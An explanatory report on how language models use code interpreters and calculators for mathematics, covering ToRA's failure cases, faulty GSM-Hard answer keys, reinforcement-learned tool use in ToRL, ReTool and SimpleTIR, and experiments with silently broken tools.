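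In the other 74 solutions, ToRA may have accepted a wrong answer from code that ran. That number is an upper limit, because the paper classifies failures by cause and does not count how many had code that ran. Some of the 74 may have included a crash or no program at all. With a sample of 100, chance alone could also shift the figure by eight or nine points. Even so, failures with no visible error probably far outnumbered those with one. ToRA's most accurate version still got about half of MATH wrong, so up to a third or so of all the problems may have ended in a wrong answer from code that ran.

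In the printed examples, Python correctly ran programs that were wrong for the question. This kind of error is the hardest for a model to notice, because rerunning the code gives the same result.

### Loud failures

An error message shows the model that something went wrong, but the model still has to find the cause. In the paper's example of a syntax error, a problem about the whole numbers from 0 to 8 at which a curve lies above the line y = x, all three of ToRA's programs failed. The first failed because it used the name x both for the unknown in the formula and for the whole numbers it was trying. Using a different letter for one of them would have fixed it.

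ToRA misdiagnosed the error and began to reason about the shape of the curve, which it mistook for a parabola. MATH supplies its diagrams as drawing code, and the code for this one contains the curve's formula. By that formula, the curve is above the line wherever (x − 0.5)(x − 2.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5) is positive. That holds for 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 26. ToRA's third program instead used x(x − 4)(x − 6)(x − 7) and tested only the numbers from 0 to 4. None of them makes that product positive, so if the syntax had been fixed, the program would have returned 0, a wrong answer, with no error message.

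In the runtime example, the task is to find whole numbers m and n such that

√(23 + √28) + √(23 − √28) = √(m + √n)

ToRA's program failed with a type error. The paper describes this case as a failure to fall back on written reasoning, but its listing shows ToRA doing just that. ToRA correctly decided to square both sides, then made mistakes in the algebra and answered (49, 72). The correct step is

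m + √n = 46 + 2√(23² − 28) = 46 + 2√501 = 46 + √2004

so the answer is (46, 2004). The cheapest check is to compare the two sides as decimals. The left side is about 9.53, and ToRA's answer makes the right side about 7.58. A second program could have computed both, and ToRA had two of its three attempts left.

### Numbers that broke a condition in the question

In the ToRA paper's example of a reasoning error, the problem was to find the smallest multiple of 13 above 500. ToRA's program returned 513, and ToRA gave that as its answer. The program added 13 to a running number, evidently starting at 500, since 513 is 500 + 13. But 500 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 13, and adding 13 doesn't change the remainder, so such a count can never reach a multiple of 13. The correct answer is 13 × 39 = 507.

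According to the question, the answer is a multiple of 13, so the simplest check is to divide 513 by 13, which leaves a remainder of 6. A model could do the division in one line of text or have Python do it.

In the example of a misread diagram, cutting an equal triangle off each corner of a square with 10-inch sides leaves an octagon with eight equal sides. The question asks for the length of a side, and ToRA answered 12.93 inches. Four of the octagon's sides lie along the sides of the square, so none can be longer than 10 inches. Comparing the answer with 10 would have been enough to reject it.

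ToRA had in fact found a useful number. The drawing code places the cuts 5√2 / (1 + √2), or about 2.93 inches, from each corner. ToRA mistook this distance for a diagonal of the octagon and added it to 10. Each side of the square loses 2.93 inches at both ends, so the right calculation is 10 − 2 × 2.93 = 4.14. The same result follows without the diagram. If the octagon's side is s, each cut removes s/√2 from a side of the square, so

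s/√2 + s + s/√2 = s(1 + √2) = 10

and s = 10(√2 − 1), or about 4.14.

Before writing any code, ToRA stated in its reasoning that the hypotenuse of a right triangle is the sum of the other two sides, which is never true. Its Python code then added the two sides and rounded the result to two decimal places, as the question required, so the wrong answer was in the expected format.

In the hallucination example, each term of a sequence is the product of the matching terms of two arithmetic sequences, in which the numbers go up or down by a fixed step. The sequence of products begins 1440, 1716, 1848, and the question asks for its eighth term. ToRA's program used two invented sequences, one starting at 1440 and rising by 36, and the other starting at 16 and rising by 2. It multiplied their eighth terms, 1692 and 30, and returned the wrong answer, 50,760.

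The easiest check here is to compare the assumed sequences with the question. Their first terms multiply to 1440 × 16 = 23,040, but the question gives the first product as 1440. The correct answer doesn't require finding the two sequences. When two arithmetic sequences are multiplied term by term, the differences between consecutive products change by a fixed amount. The first two differences are 276 and 132, so each difference is 144 less than the one before, and the sequence runs 1440, 1716, 1848, 1836, 1680, 1380, 936, 348.

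These are cases of overreliance, where a model accepts a wrong tool output that it had the means to reject. In all three, the question gives a fact that the result contradicts. GPT-4's prompt for the training data included a solution with this kind of check, the one that changes −π/2 to 3π/2 because the question limits the angle. Comparing an output with the question does not catch every error, though. If ToRA's program had returned 520, the next multiple of 13 after the right one, dividing by 13 would not have revealed the error. A failed check shows only that the answer is wrong, and the model must then find a better method. The examples may be clearer than average, since the team chose them to illustrate each cause.

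### Formulas in place of numbers

SymPy, Python's algebra library, can return an expression unchanged when it finds no simpler form, so a program can run without an error and still leave the problem unsolved. The ToRA paper shows three such cases, and ToRA responded differently in each.

**The maximum.** The example of inappropriate tool use involves three complex numbers, which one can picture as points in a plane. They lie at distances 2, 3 and 4 from the origin. The task is to find the largest possible value of

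S = |z₁ − z₂|² + |z₁ − z₃|² + |z₂ − z₃|²

which is the sum of the squared distances between the points. ToRA's program passed this expression and the three conditions to SymPy's Max function. Max picks the largest item from a list. It doesn't search for the points that make an expression as large as possible, so it returned the list with no number in it. ToRA then wrote that the largest value was 25, with no calculation to support it.

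Expanding the squares shows what the program should have found. All the products of different z's cancel when one adds the square of the sum:

S + |z₁ + z₂ + z₃|² = 3(|z₁|² + |z₂|² + |z₃|²) = 3(4 + 9 + 16) = 87

A square cannot be negative, so S is at most 87. It reaches 87 when the three numbers add up to zero, which is possible because lengths of 2, 3 and 4 can form a triangle.

A model could reject 25 without this derivation by trying one set of points. With all three on a line, at 2, 3 and −4, the sum is 1 + 36 + 49 = 86. The output should already have been a warning, since the question asks for a number and the output contained none.

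**The infinite sum.** Python also returned the sum of (k + 2) / (k! + (k + 1)! + (k + 2)!) unevaluated, and ToRA concluded that it had no simple value, although neighbouring terms cancel to leave 1/2. Taking k! out of the denominator shows why:

k! + (k + 1)! + (k + 2)! = k! (1 + (k + 1) + (k + 1)(k + 2)) = k! (k + 2)²

so each term of the sum is

(k + 2) / (k! (k + 2)²) = 1 / (k! (k + 2)) = (k + 1) / (k + 2)! = 1/(k + 1)! − 1/(k + 2)!

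The easiest check is to add a few terms. The first four, 1/3, 1/8, 1/30 and 1/144, already add up to 0.4986, and a second program could have summed them in one line. The only evidence for ToRA's answer that there was no simple value was that SymPy had not found one.

In the problem about two perfect squares that differ by 133, ToRA did reject its first program's output, a formula that still contained an unknown, and went on to find the right answer, 205. Its written reasoning compared the two possible pairs of square roots, 13 and 6 or 67 and 66, and chose the smaller pair. The second program only calculated 13² + 6².

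Luckily, ToRA's first program stopped at a formula. A slightly longer program might have looked for the formula's smallest value over all real numbers, which is 133. That value comes from 133 and 0, which differ by 133, but 133 is not a perfect square. The program would then have output a plausible but wrong whole number, with no visible reason to start again.

In all three cases, checking whether the output was a number would have shown that the problem was unfinished. ToRA corrected itself in only one of them, which the paper included to show self-correction. The examples do not show how often ToRA does this in general, but the same model corrected an unfinished result in one problem and made up a number to replace one in another.

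### How GSM-Hard penalises doubt

Most mathematics tests compare a model's final answer with an answer key, so a model that questions an output scores higher only if doing so leads it to the answer in the key. This is reasonable when the key is right and the question has an answer. GSM-Hard often does not meet these conditions, because its makers did not check that the altered questions still made sense.

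One question, which the ToRA paper prints as a sample of the dataset, concerns Jean, who has 30 lollipops and eats 8,714,250 of them. Jean then packs the rest in bags of 8,714,250, and the model has to work out how many bags that fills. Carried out mechanically, the calculation is

(30 − 8,714,250) / 8,714,250 ≈ −0.999997

Most answers in the key come from rerunning programs, and a rerun for this question would give this negative fraction of a bag. The sensible response is that nobody can eat more lollipops than there are, but no numerical answer in a key can match that response.

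Liao and colleagues printed three GSM-Hard questions with the answers from the answer key, ToRA and their own model, MARIO. In the first, three friends have caught 780,786 Pokémon in total, and the question gives enough relations between their counts to work out how many Stan has. The second asks how many of a farmer's 3,016,226 chickens and cows are chickens if the animals have 70 legs in total. In the third, Lori earns $8 an hour and wants to buy shoes for $320 and a belt for $3,021,379.

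| Question | Answer key | ToRA | MARIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan's Pokémon | 147 | 1,041,037/3 | None |
| Chickens on the farm | 6,032,417 | 6,032,417 | None |
| Hours Lori must work | 377,712.375 | 377,712.375 | 377,713 |

Both models are scored as wrong on the Pokémon question, but the answer key is wrong. The program that produced the key still used 339, the total from the original question, so it returned the original answer. ToRA's fraction correctly solves the equations for the new total. MARIO's program gave the same fraction, but MARIO then used Python to check whether it was a whole number and declined to answer because it wasn't.

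The farm problem has 3,016,226 animals but only 70 legs, so its equations can be solved only with −3,016,191 cows and 6,032,417 chickens. The answer key lists 6,032,417 as correct. ToRA reached this number through two mistakes that cancel out. Its program counted all 3,016,226 animals as cows, added the chickens on top, and returned −6,032,417. ToRA then dropped the minus sign in its final sentence, so its answer matched the key.

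MARIO set up the right equations, got a negative number of animals and kept checking until it reached its step limit. Its explanation mixed up the cows and the chickens, and it treated its correct equations, rather than the question, as the likely source of the error. Still, it correctly concluded that something was wrong. The test gave it no credit, but did credit the model whose answer hid the problem.

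Lori's case is less clear because the rounded and unrounded answers are both reasonable. MARIO rounded up to a whole number of hours, but a person can work part of an hour, and only the unrounded answer matches the answer key.

Liao and colleagues blame such cases for MARIO's score of 50.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 56.0% for the same-sized ToRA-Code-7B. They do not report the number of refusals. MARIO also scored 2.5 points lower on the original GSM8K questions, so refusals and rounding may account for only part of the six-point gap.

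### Counting the faulty items

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, came closer to a count. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama on solutions written by ToRA models. The resulting model, which is closely related to ToRA, solved 70.3% of GSM8K but only 54.8% of GSM-Hard, and the team investigated why.

Part of the gap arose when the model wrote its final answer. It often rounded decimals when a question asked for a number of objects, and dropped the minus sign when a question asked how much something had fallen. GSM-Hard's answer key contains the raw results, so the model lost credit for these changes. Scoring the code's output instead of the final answer raised accuracy by 8.5 points to 63.3%, a difference of about 112 of the 1,319 questions.

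Rounding a count is often what the question requires, but removing a minus sign can conceal an impossible result, as it did with the chickens. The score treats both adjustments the same way, and a model gets no credit for explaining why the result is impossible.

The team then read the first 50 questions that the model still got wrong and found errors in the answer key for 25 of them. As with Stan's Pokémon, the solution program often kept an old number. If half of all the remaining failures have a wrong key, about 18% of GSM-Hard does. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and not random. A question like Jean's could make no sense even if its key follows correctly from its numbers, and neither study counts such questions.

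The faulty answer keys also distort comparisons between methods. GPT-4 scored 64.7% on GSM-Hard with chain of thought and 77.6% with PAL. PAL submits the program's output unchanged, so it cannot lose credit by rounding the answer or refusing to give one. Some of its 13-point advantage must come from better arithmetic, since the numbers are large, but some may come from faulty keys that match raw program outputs. No experiment separates these two effects for GPT-4.

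### Wrong keys in ordinary tests

Faulty keys also occur in tests with realistic numbers, though less often. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including SVAMP and GSM8K. One SVAMP question says that Jake brought 6 balloons to a park and bought 3 more there, then asks how many he brought. The key gives 9, so a program that adds 6 and 3 is marked correct, while the right answer, 6, is marked wrong. Another question has a misprint that compares a grasshopper's jump with itself, then asks how far the frog jumped. The key gives 11 inches, which a model can reach only by guessing what the writer meant, and a model that points out the misprint gets no credit.

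Errors in the answer key can also affect training, because ToRA selected its training solutions by comparing their answers with a key. When Liao and colleagues prepared MARIO's data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not match the key on about 100 GSM8K training questions. The team reviewed these by hand and found mistakes in both the models' answers and the key. When a key is wrong, a filter like ToRA's discards every correct solution to that question. This affects at most 1 or 2% of the training questions, so it can explain little of ToRA's tendency to accept outputs.

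Liao and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using GSM-Hard until someone fixes its errors. Chen and colleagues built a generator to replace it. For each GSM8K question, the generator takes the most common solution program, changes the numbers and reruns it, trying new numbers up to 50 times if the program crashes or returns a negative answer. It then runs the other known solution programs on the same numbers and accepts the answer only if they all agree. This should remove most outdated answer keys and negative answers, although the described procedure does not reject fractions of people or animals.

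A cleaned-up test is fairer to models that question their outputs, but it also gives them fewer reasons to do so. Measuring whether they do so requires flawed questions and an answer key that credits them for pointing out the flaw, as in the GSM-Plus variation that leaves out a needed fact.

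## Later models trained by reinforcement learning, and correct tool outputs they ignored

ToRA learned to use Python by imitating finished solutions. Three methods from 2025, ToRL, ReTool and SimpleTIR, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. On a hard mathematics competition, the resulting models scored 14 to 28 percentage points higher than the same models trained without tools, and they often ran code to check their own work, which ToRA seldom did. But they sometimes ignored correct results. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues audited more than 32,000 solutions by models of this kind. In at least 15% of the wrong ones, Python had returned the correct result and the model had kept its own wrong answer.

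### From copied solutions to rewarded attempts

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained by imitation is tied to the patterns in its training data and does not learn when a tool is worth using. ToRA's filters also kept only solutions that ended in a correct answer. Reinforcement learning uses wrong attempts too, by making them less likely, and counts a solution that recovers from a crash as a success.

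All three methods started from versions of Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models. The table gives the reported percentage of problems each solved on AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems.

| Method | Starting model | Training before reinforcement learning | With Python | Without Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | None added | 43.3 | about 29 |
| ReTool | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | Fine-tuning on solutions with code | 67.0 | 40.0 |
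| SimpleTIR | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | None added | 50.5 | 22.1 |

The test has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so ToRL's 14-point lead amounts to about four problems. Its lead on other tests was smaller.

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained a model on 28,740 competition questions without showing it example solutions. The prompt asked it to combine reasoning in words with programs. During the first 100 training steps, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%. By default, the model could run one program per attempt. Allowing two raised average accuracy by about two points but lengthened the average training step from 237 seconds to 288. Without tools, a step averaged 118 seconds.

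Li and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point from the reward when code failed to run. This did not improve accuracy, and they suspect it pushed the model towards programs too simple to solve the problem.

### How ReTool was trained

ReTool, from ByteDance, begins with a "cold start", a round of fine-tuning that teaches the model the format. The team collected solutions written entirely in words and had a language model replace the hand calculations with Python code and the code's output. They dropped every solution whose final answer was wrong and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on the rest.

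In these examples, code replaces a calculation in a text solution that was already correct. The code's output therefore presumably agreed with the surrounding reasoning almost every time, so the model got little practice during the cold start in resolving conflicts between them.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts, which alternate between reasoning, code and the code's output, as ToRA's did. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and −1 otherwise.

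The reward does not depend on whether the code ran. Feng and colleagues kept it simple to give the model fewer ways to earn reward without solving problems and more freedom in how it solved them.

The software then uses the attempt's reward to adjust the probability of each token. The adjustment depends on the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. ToRL and SimpleTIR calculate it by comparing attempts at the same problem. If 4 of ToRL's 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average reward is (4 − 12) / 16 = −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.87, gives advantages of about 1.7 and −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. ReTool uses a related algorithm, PPO, which typically has a second network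 estimate the expected reward.

For each attempt, training then tries to increase

J = (1 / Σ mₜ) · Σ mₜ · min(ρₜA, clip(ρₜ)A)

Here A is the advantage, and ρₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If A is positive, J grows as the model makes the attempt's tokens more likely. The clip function limits ρₜ to a range around 1 (0.8 to 1.28 in SimpleTIR) so that one lucky attempt can't change the model too much.

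The mask mₜ excludes tool outputs from the loss, as in ToRA's training. It is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the software inserted.

The mask matters more when training also uses failures. In the example of the shop that sold 299 lamps at $89 each and refunded nine, a model that overlooks the refunds, multiplies 299 by 89 and answers 26,611 earns a reward of −1. Without the mask, training would make the model less likely to predict 26,611 for 299 × 89, although the multiplication is right. Li and colleagues give a different reason for the mask, which is that it stops the model from memorising particular outputs. Both teams found that the mask made training more stable.

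### What ReTool gained

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 before this training, 40.9% after the cold start alone, and 67.0% after reinforcement learning with Python. Feng and colleagues also trained the same model to reason only in words, with its own cold start, and it reached 40.0% after more than twice as many training steps. The gap was narrower on AIME 2025, where the model trained with Python solved 49.3% and the words-only model solved 36.7%.

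One AIME problem from the paper shows how the interpreter can help. It asks for the largest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and then for the sum of the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1000. Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in words, found N = 5624 and answered 5 + 624 = 629. 5624 has the required property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7, but it is not the largest such number. Because 9 and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 7, replacing the 2 with a 9 gives 5694, which also has the property. After training, the model used Python to try the possible digits from largest to smallest, found 5694 and correctly answered 699.

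Leading models still do better with tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results on the test of that name, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, answered 56.8% of the test's 2,500 questions correctly without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the test and marked answers taken from them as wrong, so leaked answers should explain little of the gain. These figures compare one model with and without tools, whereas ReTool's compare two models trained differently. They also do not separate the effect of running code from that of searching.

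### Learning to check, with one reward per attempt

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied how the newer models reach their answers by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the methods in correct solutions from ReTool and from their own 32-billion-parameter model.

| Pattern in correct solutions | ReTool | SimpleTIR |
|---|---|---|
| Checks its own result, in code or in words | 82.4% | 86.0% |
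| Writes new code after a bug | 25.8% | 38.0% |
| Solves separate parts with separate programs | 18.9% | 46.5% |

In an example from the ToRL paper, several people share 12 balls numbered 1 to 12 so that their totals are equal. The model first reasoned in words that one person's other three balls were 2, 10 and 13, although no ball has the number 13. It then wrote a program to check, got 3, 10 and 12, and corrected its answer. Both sets add up to 25, so checking the sum would not have exposed the mistake.

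In ReTool's main example of self-correction, a program failed because it called an undefined function, and the model added the definition. Feng and colleagues call this an "aha moment" because the training data contained no explicit examples of such repairs. The example doesn't test whether the model would notice a wrong number from a program that ran without an error.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* that stronger models check intermediate results and revise failed attempts more often than weaker ones. When the team added examples of this behaviour to ReTool-style training, two of three models became more accurate, but the third, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, did worse than with the standard training.

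Training models to use several programs in a row proved difficult. Tool outputs look unlike most of the text from a model's original training, and Xue and colleagues found that reading them made the model's next tokens more erratic. The effect grew with each turn, until some attempts ended in nonsense and training collapsed. Masking the outputs did not prevent this, because the model still had to read them. Their solution was to exclude from the update any attempt with a void turn, in which the model writes neither a complete program nor a final answer. With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 50.5% of AIME 2024. With the same multi-turn training but without the rule, it solved 20.8%, slightly less than without tools.

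They also point to a weakness of any reward based only on the final answer. An attempt that goes wrong at the end receives one negative reward, which applies equally to the good steps at the beginning. For example, if a program returns the right number and the model then rejects it, the reward of −1 makes both the program and the rejection less likely. Over many attempts, the reward still favours sensible trust in tools, since ignoring a correct output usually leads to a wrong answer, but it never identifies the sentence in which the model made the wrong choice.

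*MATCH* (2026), a paper on training models to call tools, describes two later methods that give partial credit. ToolRL scores the tool's name, the input names and the input values separately. AutoTIR's score combines the correctness of the answer, the format and misuse of tools. ToolRL's three scores depend only on the call, which the model writes before the tool returns any output, so they cannot teach the model what to do with that output.

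### How often the models ignored a correct output

Xu and colleagues studied eight open models trained by reinforcement learning, including versions of ToRL, ReTool and SimpleTIR. They gave a language model judge the question, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt. The judge decided whether the reasoning contradicted Python's output and, if so, which of the two the tested model had followed.

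In 40 to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning. In a separate check of four models on four test sets, wrong answers in which Python had returned the correct result, which the paper calls Tool Ignored, made up at least 15% of the errors in each of the 16 combinations.

The two findings are compatible because a model can be right to reject an output and still answer wrongly. The first finding implies that models overrode Python in more than 20 to 30% of their wrong answers. In some of those cases the program must have solved the wrong problem, so both its output and the model's answer were wrong. The audit covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out every case in which a model rejected a bad output and then found the right answer. It therefore shows that ignoring correct outputs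 is a common cause of errors, but not that a model should always defer to Python.

These percentages depend on the judge's labels, and the paper reports no comparison of those labels with human ones. To find Tool Ignored cases, the judge was told to check only whether Python's result was correct. A solution could therefore be labeled Tool Ignored even if the model accepted the right result but wrote it in a form that the scoring program rejected. In the ToRA paper's sample of 100 failures, five were grading errors.

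The prompts may also have contributed to the result. In this study, the prompt for the SimpleTIR models described the code's output as only auxiliary and included the words "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The prompt printed in the SimpleTIR paper contains no such sentence. Only two of the eight models received this instruction, so it cannot explain the result in all four models of the separate check.

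### A correct 17 and a wrong 18

The paper's main example asks for the smallest distance a between the origin and a point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and wants the answer as a². By Pythagoras, the squared distance to a point on the curve is

x² + y² = x² + (x²/2 − 9)²

Writing u for x² gives

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81 = (u − 16)²/4 + 17

A square cannot be negative, so the smallest value is 17, at u = 16. The nearest points are (4, −1) and (−4, −1). Python returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

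The model could have settled the conflict by checking one point, without repeating the derivation. The point (4, −1) lies on the curve, because 16/2 − 9 = −1, and its squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17, so 18 cannot be the minimum. The wrong answer may have come from the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which have a squared distance of x² = 18.

In the second example, all but one of the interior angles of a convex polygon add up to 1070°, and the question asks for the number of sides. The interior angles of a polygon with n sides add up to (n − 2) × 180°. The missing angle is between 0° and 180°, so the full sum is between 1070° and 1250°. The only multiple of 180° in that range is 1080°, so the polygon has eight sides and the missing angle is 10°. Again, Python returned the correct answer and the model gave a different one.

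This is the reverse of most of ToRA's printed failures, in which the model accepted a number that the question ruled out. Both mistakes could come from not checking the answer against the question. The newer models often reason at length in words before they run any code. When Python then returns a different number, the model already has a complete argument for its own answer, which may make it more likely to keep that answer. The study did not test this explanation.

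### A remedy based on confidence in the code

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, which changes how a trained model is run and leaves its parameters alone. It rests on their observation that models write code with more certainty when the reasoning before it is sound. The software does the following each time the model calls Python:

1. It halts generation when the code is finished and picks out the tokens of the code.
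2. For each of these tokens, it takes the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at that position.
3. It combines the probabilities into a confidence score by taking their geometric mean. For n tokens, this is the nth root of their product.
4. If the score is at least 0.96, it adds a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that it has great confidence in the code and should believe the result. Otherwise, it adds one saying that it has no confidence in the code and should consider improving it or changing its reasoning.

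Suppose the code is 299 * 89 and that it consists of three tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Confident | Less confident |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| * | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 89 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.941 | 0.776 |
| Geometric mean (cube root) | 0.980 | 0.919 |
| Added sentence | Believe the result | Rethink |

The team chose the geometric mean because low probabilities lower it more than they lower an ordinary average, and because longer code does not in itself lower it. But in a long program, one doubtful token has little effect. If the model is certain of 99 tokens in a 100-token program and gives the other a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977, which still passes. A second such token would lower it to 0.955. The score could therefore miss a single wrong digit. Some of the models also choose their tokens partly at random, and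 the printed formula uses the probability of the most likely token even when the model wrote a different one.

To test the idea behind the score, the team used a separate model, trained to grade reasoning steps, to rate the text before each program. Its ratings rose roughly in line with confidence in the code. Accuracy was stable at thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 and fell at both extremes. It dropped significantly at a very low threshold, where the software always instructs the model to trust Python's output. Always trusting the output is therefore a poor policy even when the interpreter works perfectly, because the program may solve the wrong problem.

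### How much the remedy gained

The remedy raised the eight models' accuracy, averaged over five mathematics test sets, by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Cases of Tool Ignored became much rarer but did not disappear, because the models did not always follow the added sentence. The four models whose token counts the paper reports also wrote 5 to 11% fewer tokens, presumably because they produced less text disputing correct results.

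SimpleTIR with 7 billion parameters improved by 16.6 points on the Minerva test set but by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on the other four, so most of its average gain of 5.0 points came from Minerva.

Some models also started from lower scores than their creators had reported, which is another reason for caution. The table shows the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved.

| Model | Creators' report | Xu and colleagues, without the remedy | With the remedy |
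|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL, 7 billion | 43.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| SimpleTIR, 7 billion | 50.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| SimpleTIR, 32 billion | 59.9 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| ReTool, 32 billion | 67.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

On this test, the remedy mostly brought SimpleTIR and ReTool back towards the scores their creators had measured without it. The different prompt may explain part of the gap for SimpleTIR. ToRL started at its published score and still gained 3.4 points, but that is one problem out of 30. On AIME 2025, which the team used as a fresh test, three of the 7-billion-parameter models gained 4.4 to 6.7 points, or one to two problems.

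### What confidence in the code cannot detect

The score depends only on the model's probabilities for the code it wrote, so it doesn't show whether the tool worked. Suppose the calculator from *Tools Fail*, which sometimes changes a digit, wrongly returns 26,911 for 299 × 89. The score would still be 0.980, and the software would still prompt the model to trust the result. The remedy would then encourage overreliance. All the tests used working Python interpreters, so they could not reveal this problem. Training a model with corrupted outputs addresses it more directly.

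Misread questions are also hard to detect this way. A model that overlooks the nine refunded lamps can be confident in 299 * 89, because the code is correct for the problem as the model misread it. The grading experiment suggests that flawed reasoning often lowers confidence, but it did not separate missed facts from other errors.

Xu and colleagues did not test search engines, which they leave for later work. The score would probably be a weaker guide for search than for code, because a model can write a query with complete confidence and still receive an outdated or false page. They say that the problem should eventually be dealt with during training.

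## Experiments with calculators and other tools that fail silently

Sun and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models notice that a tool is broken, whereas Xu and colleagues used only working interpreters. They gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message. Most did far worse with it than with no calculator, although a two-sentence warning recovered much of the loss for some. In experiments from 2026, with newer models and longer tasks, models still missed many silent errors, and could notice a wrong output but fail to recover from it.

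### A calculator that returns wrong answers

Sun and colleagues generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three random integers and two operations. The integers ranged up to 20 in the easy equations, 100 in the medium ones and 1,000 in the hard ones. The prompt already contained the calculator call and its result, so the models did not have to write the call. For (2 + 3) × 5, a working calculator showed 25, while the broken one showed 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a flipped sign).

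The table shows the percentage of equations each model solved. The third column gives each model's best score without a calculator. The models reached these scores by reasoning step by step, in most cases with five worked examples.

| Model | No tool, immediate answer | No tool, best method | Working calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.0 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
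| Command-R | 34.3 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 62.0 | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

The two Command models are from Cohere. The percentages are for models that were all in use in 2024, and all five are far behind the models of late 2026.

GPT-3.5 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 85% of the equations when it worked alone to 23% when it saw a wrong result. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. This is overreliance, since they could often have found the right answer themselves. The opposite failure occurred with the working calculator, when Command-R got about 14% of the equations wrong despite having the right answer in its prompt.

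### What a warning recovered

The team then tried three kinds of help in the prompt:

- A disclaimer, which told the model that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output.
- The same disclaimer with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the calculator's answer.
- A checklist, which asked whether the sign, the size, the last digit and then all the digits were correct.

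The table shows accuracy with the broken calculator. In the last two columns, the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist | Steps, no warning | Steps and disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 53 | 44 | 46 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 82 | 85 | 85 | 86 | 89 |
| Command-R | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 29 | 42 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 76 | 79 | 81 | 60 | 84 |
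| Gemini 1.5 | 84 | 90 | 76 | 87 | 93 | 95 |

The disclaimer alone added 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 19 for Command-R+, but nothing for Command-R. The longer forms of help were not reliably better, even though the team computed the confidence score from the number of characters by which the displayed answer differed from the right one, information that no real calculator would have.

When the prompt combined the disclaimer, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, every model except Command-R scored slightly higher with the broken calculator than its best score without a calculator. A corrupted answer may still help a model that does not accept it outright, because most of the digits are usually right.

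### Which errors the models caught

To test whether the models could spot calculator errors separately from solving equations, Sun and colleagues asked them only to accept or reject the calculator's answer. They used 300 wrong answers and 300 right ones, so guessing would score 50%. Without any warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly and GPT-4 92%. GPT-3.5 could therefore often recognise a wrong output when asked about it directly, although it usually copied such outputs when asked for the answer.

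In this experiment, warnings led the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, to reject many correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning also caused some false rejections, mostly because a model miscopied the equation, so the calculator's answer didn't match its version.

Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far the number was from the truth. Replacing 123 with 119 changes two characters but moves the value by only 4, while replacing it with −123 adds one character and moves the value by 246. This suggests that the models compared digits as text more than they estimated sizes, though GPT-4 and Gemini were best at catching flipped signs. Every model's rejection rate dropped sharply for answers above a million.

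Models caught errors more easily on equations they could solve on their own. But GPT-4, Gemini and Command-R+ also rejected most of the wrong answers to equations they could not solve, so a model can reject a wrong answer without being able to calculate the right one.

### Errors in a simulated household

The calculator's errors were artificial, so Sun and colleagues used ALFRED for more natural ones. ALFRED is a simulator in which a robot carries out household instructions such as placing a cooked apple in the sink. The robot relies on an object detector, which lists the objects in the camera's view, and an action planner, which proposes the next move. If the detector labels a tomato as an apple, the planner sends the robot to the wrong object, and no error message appears.

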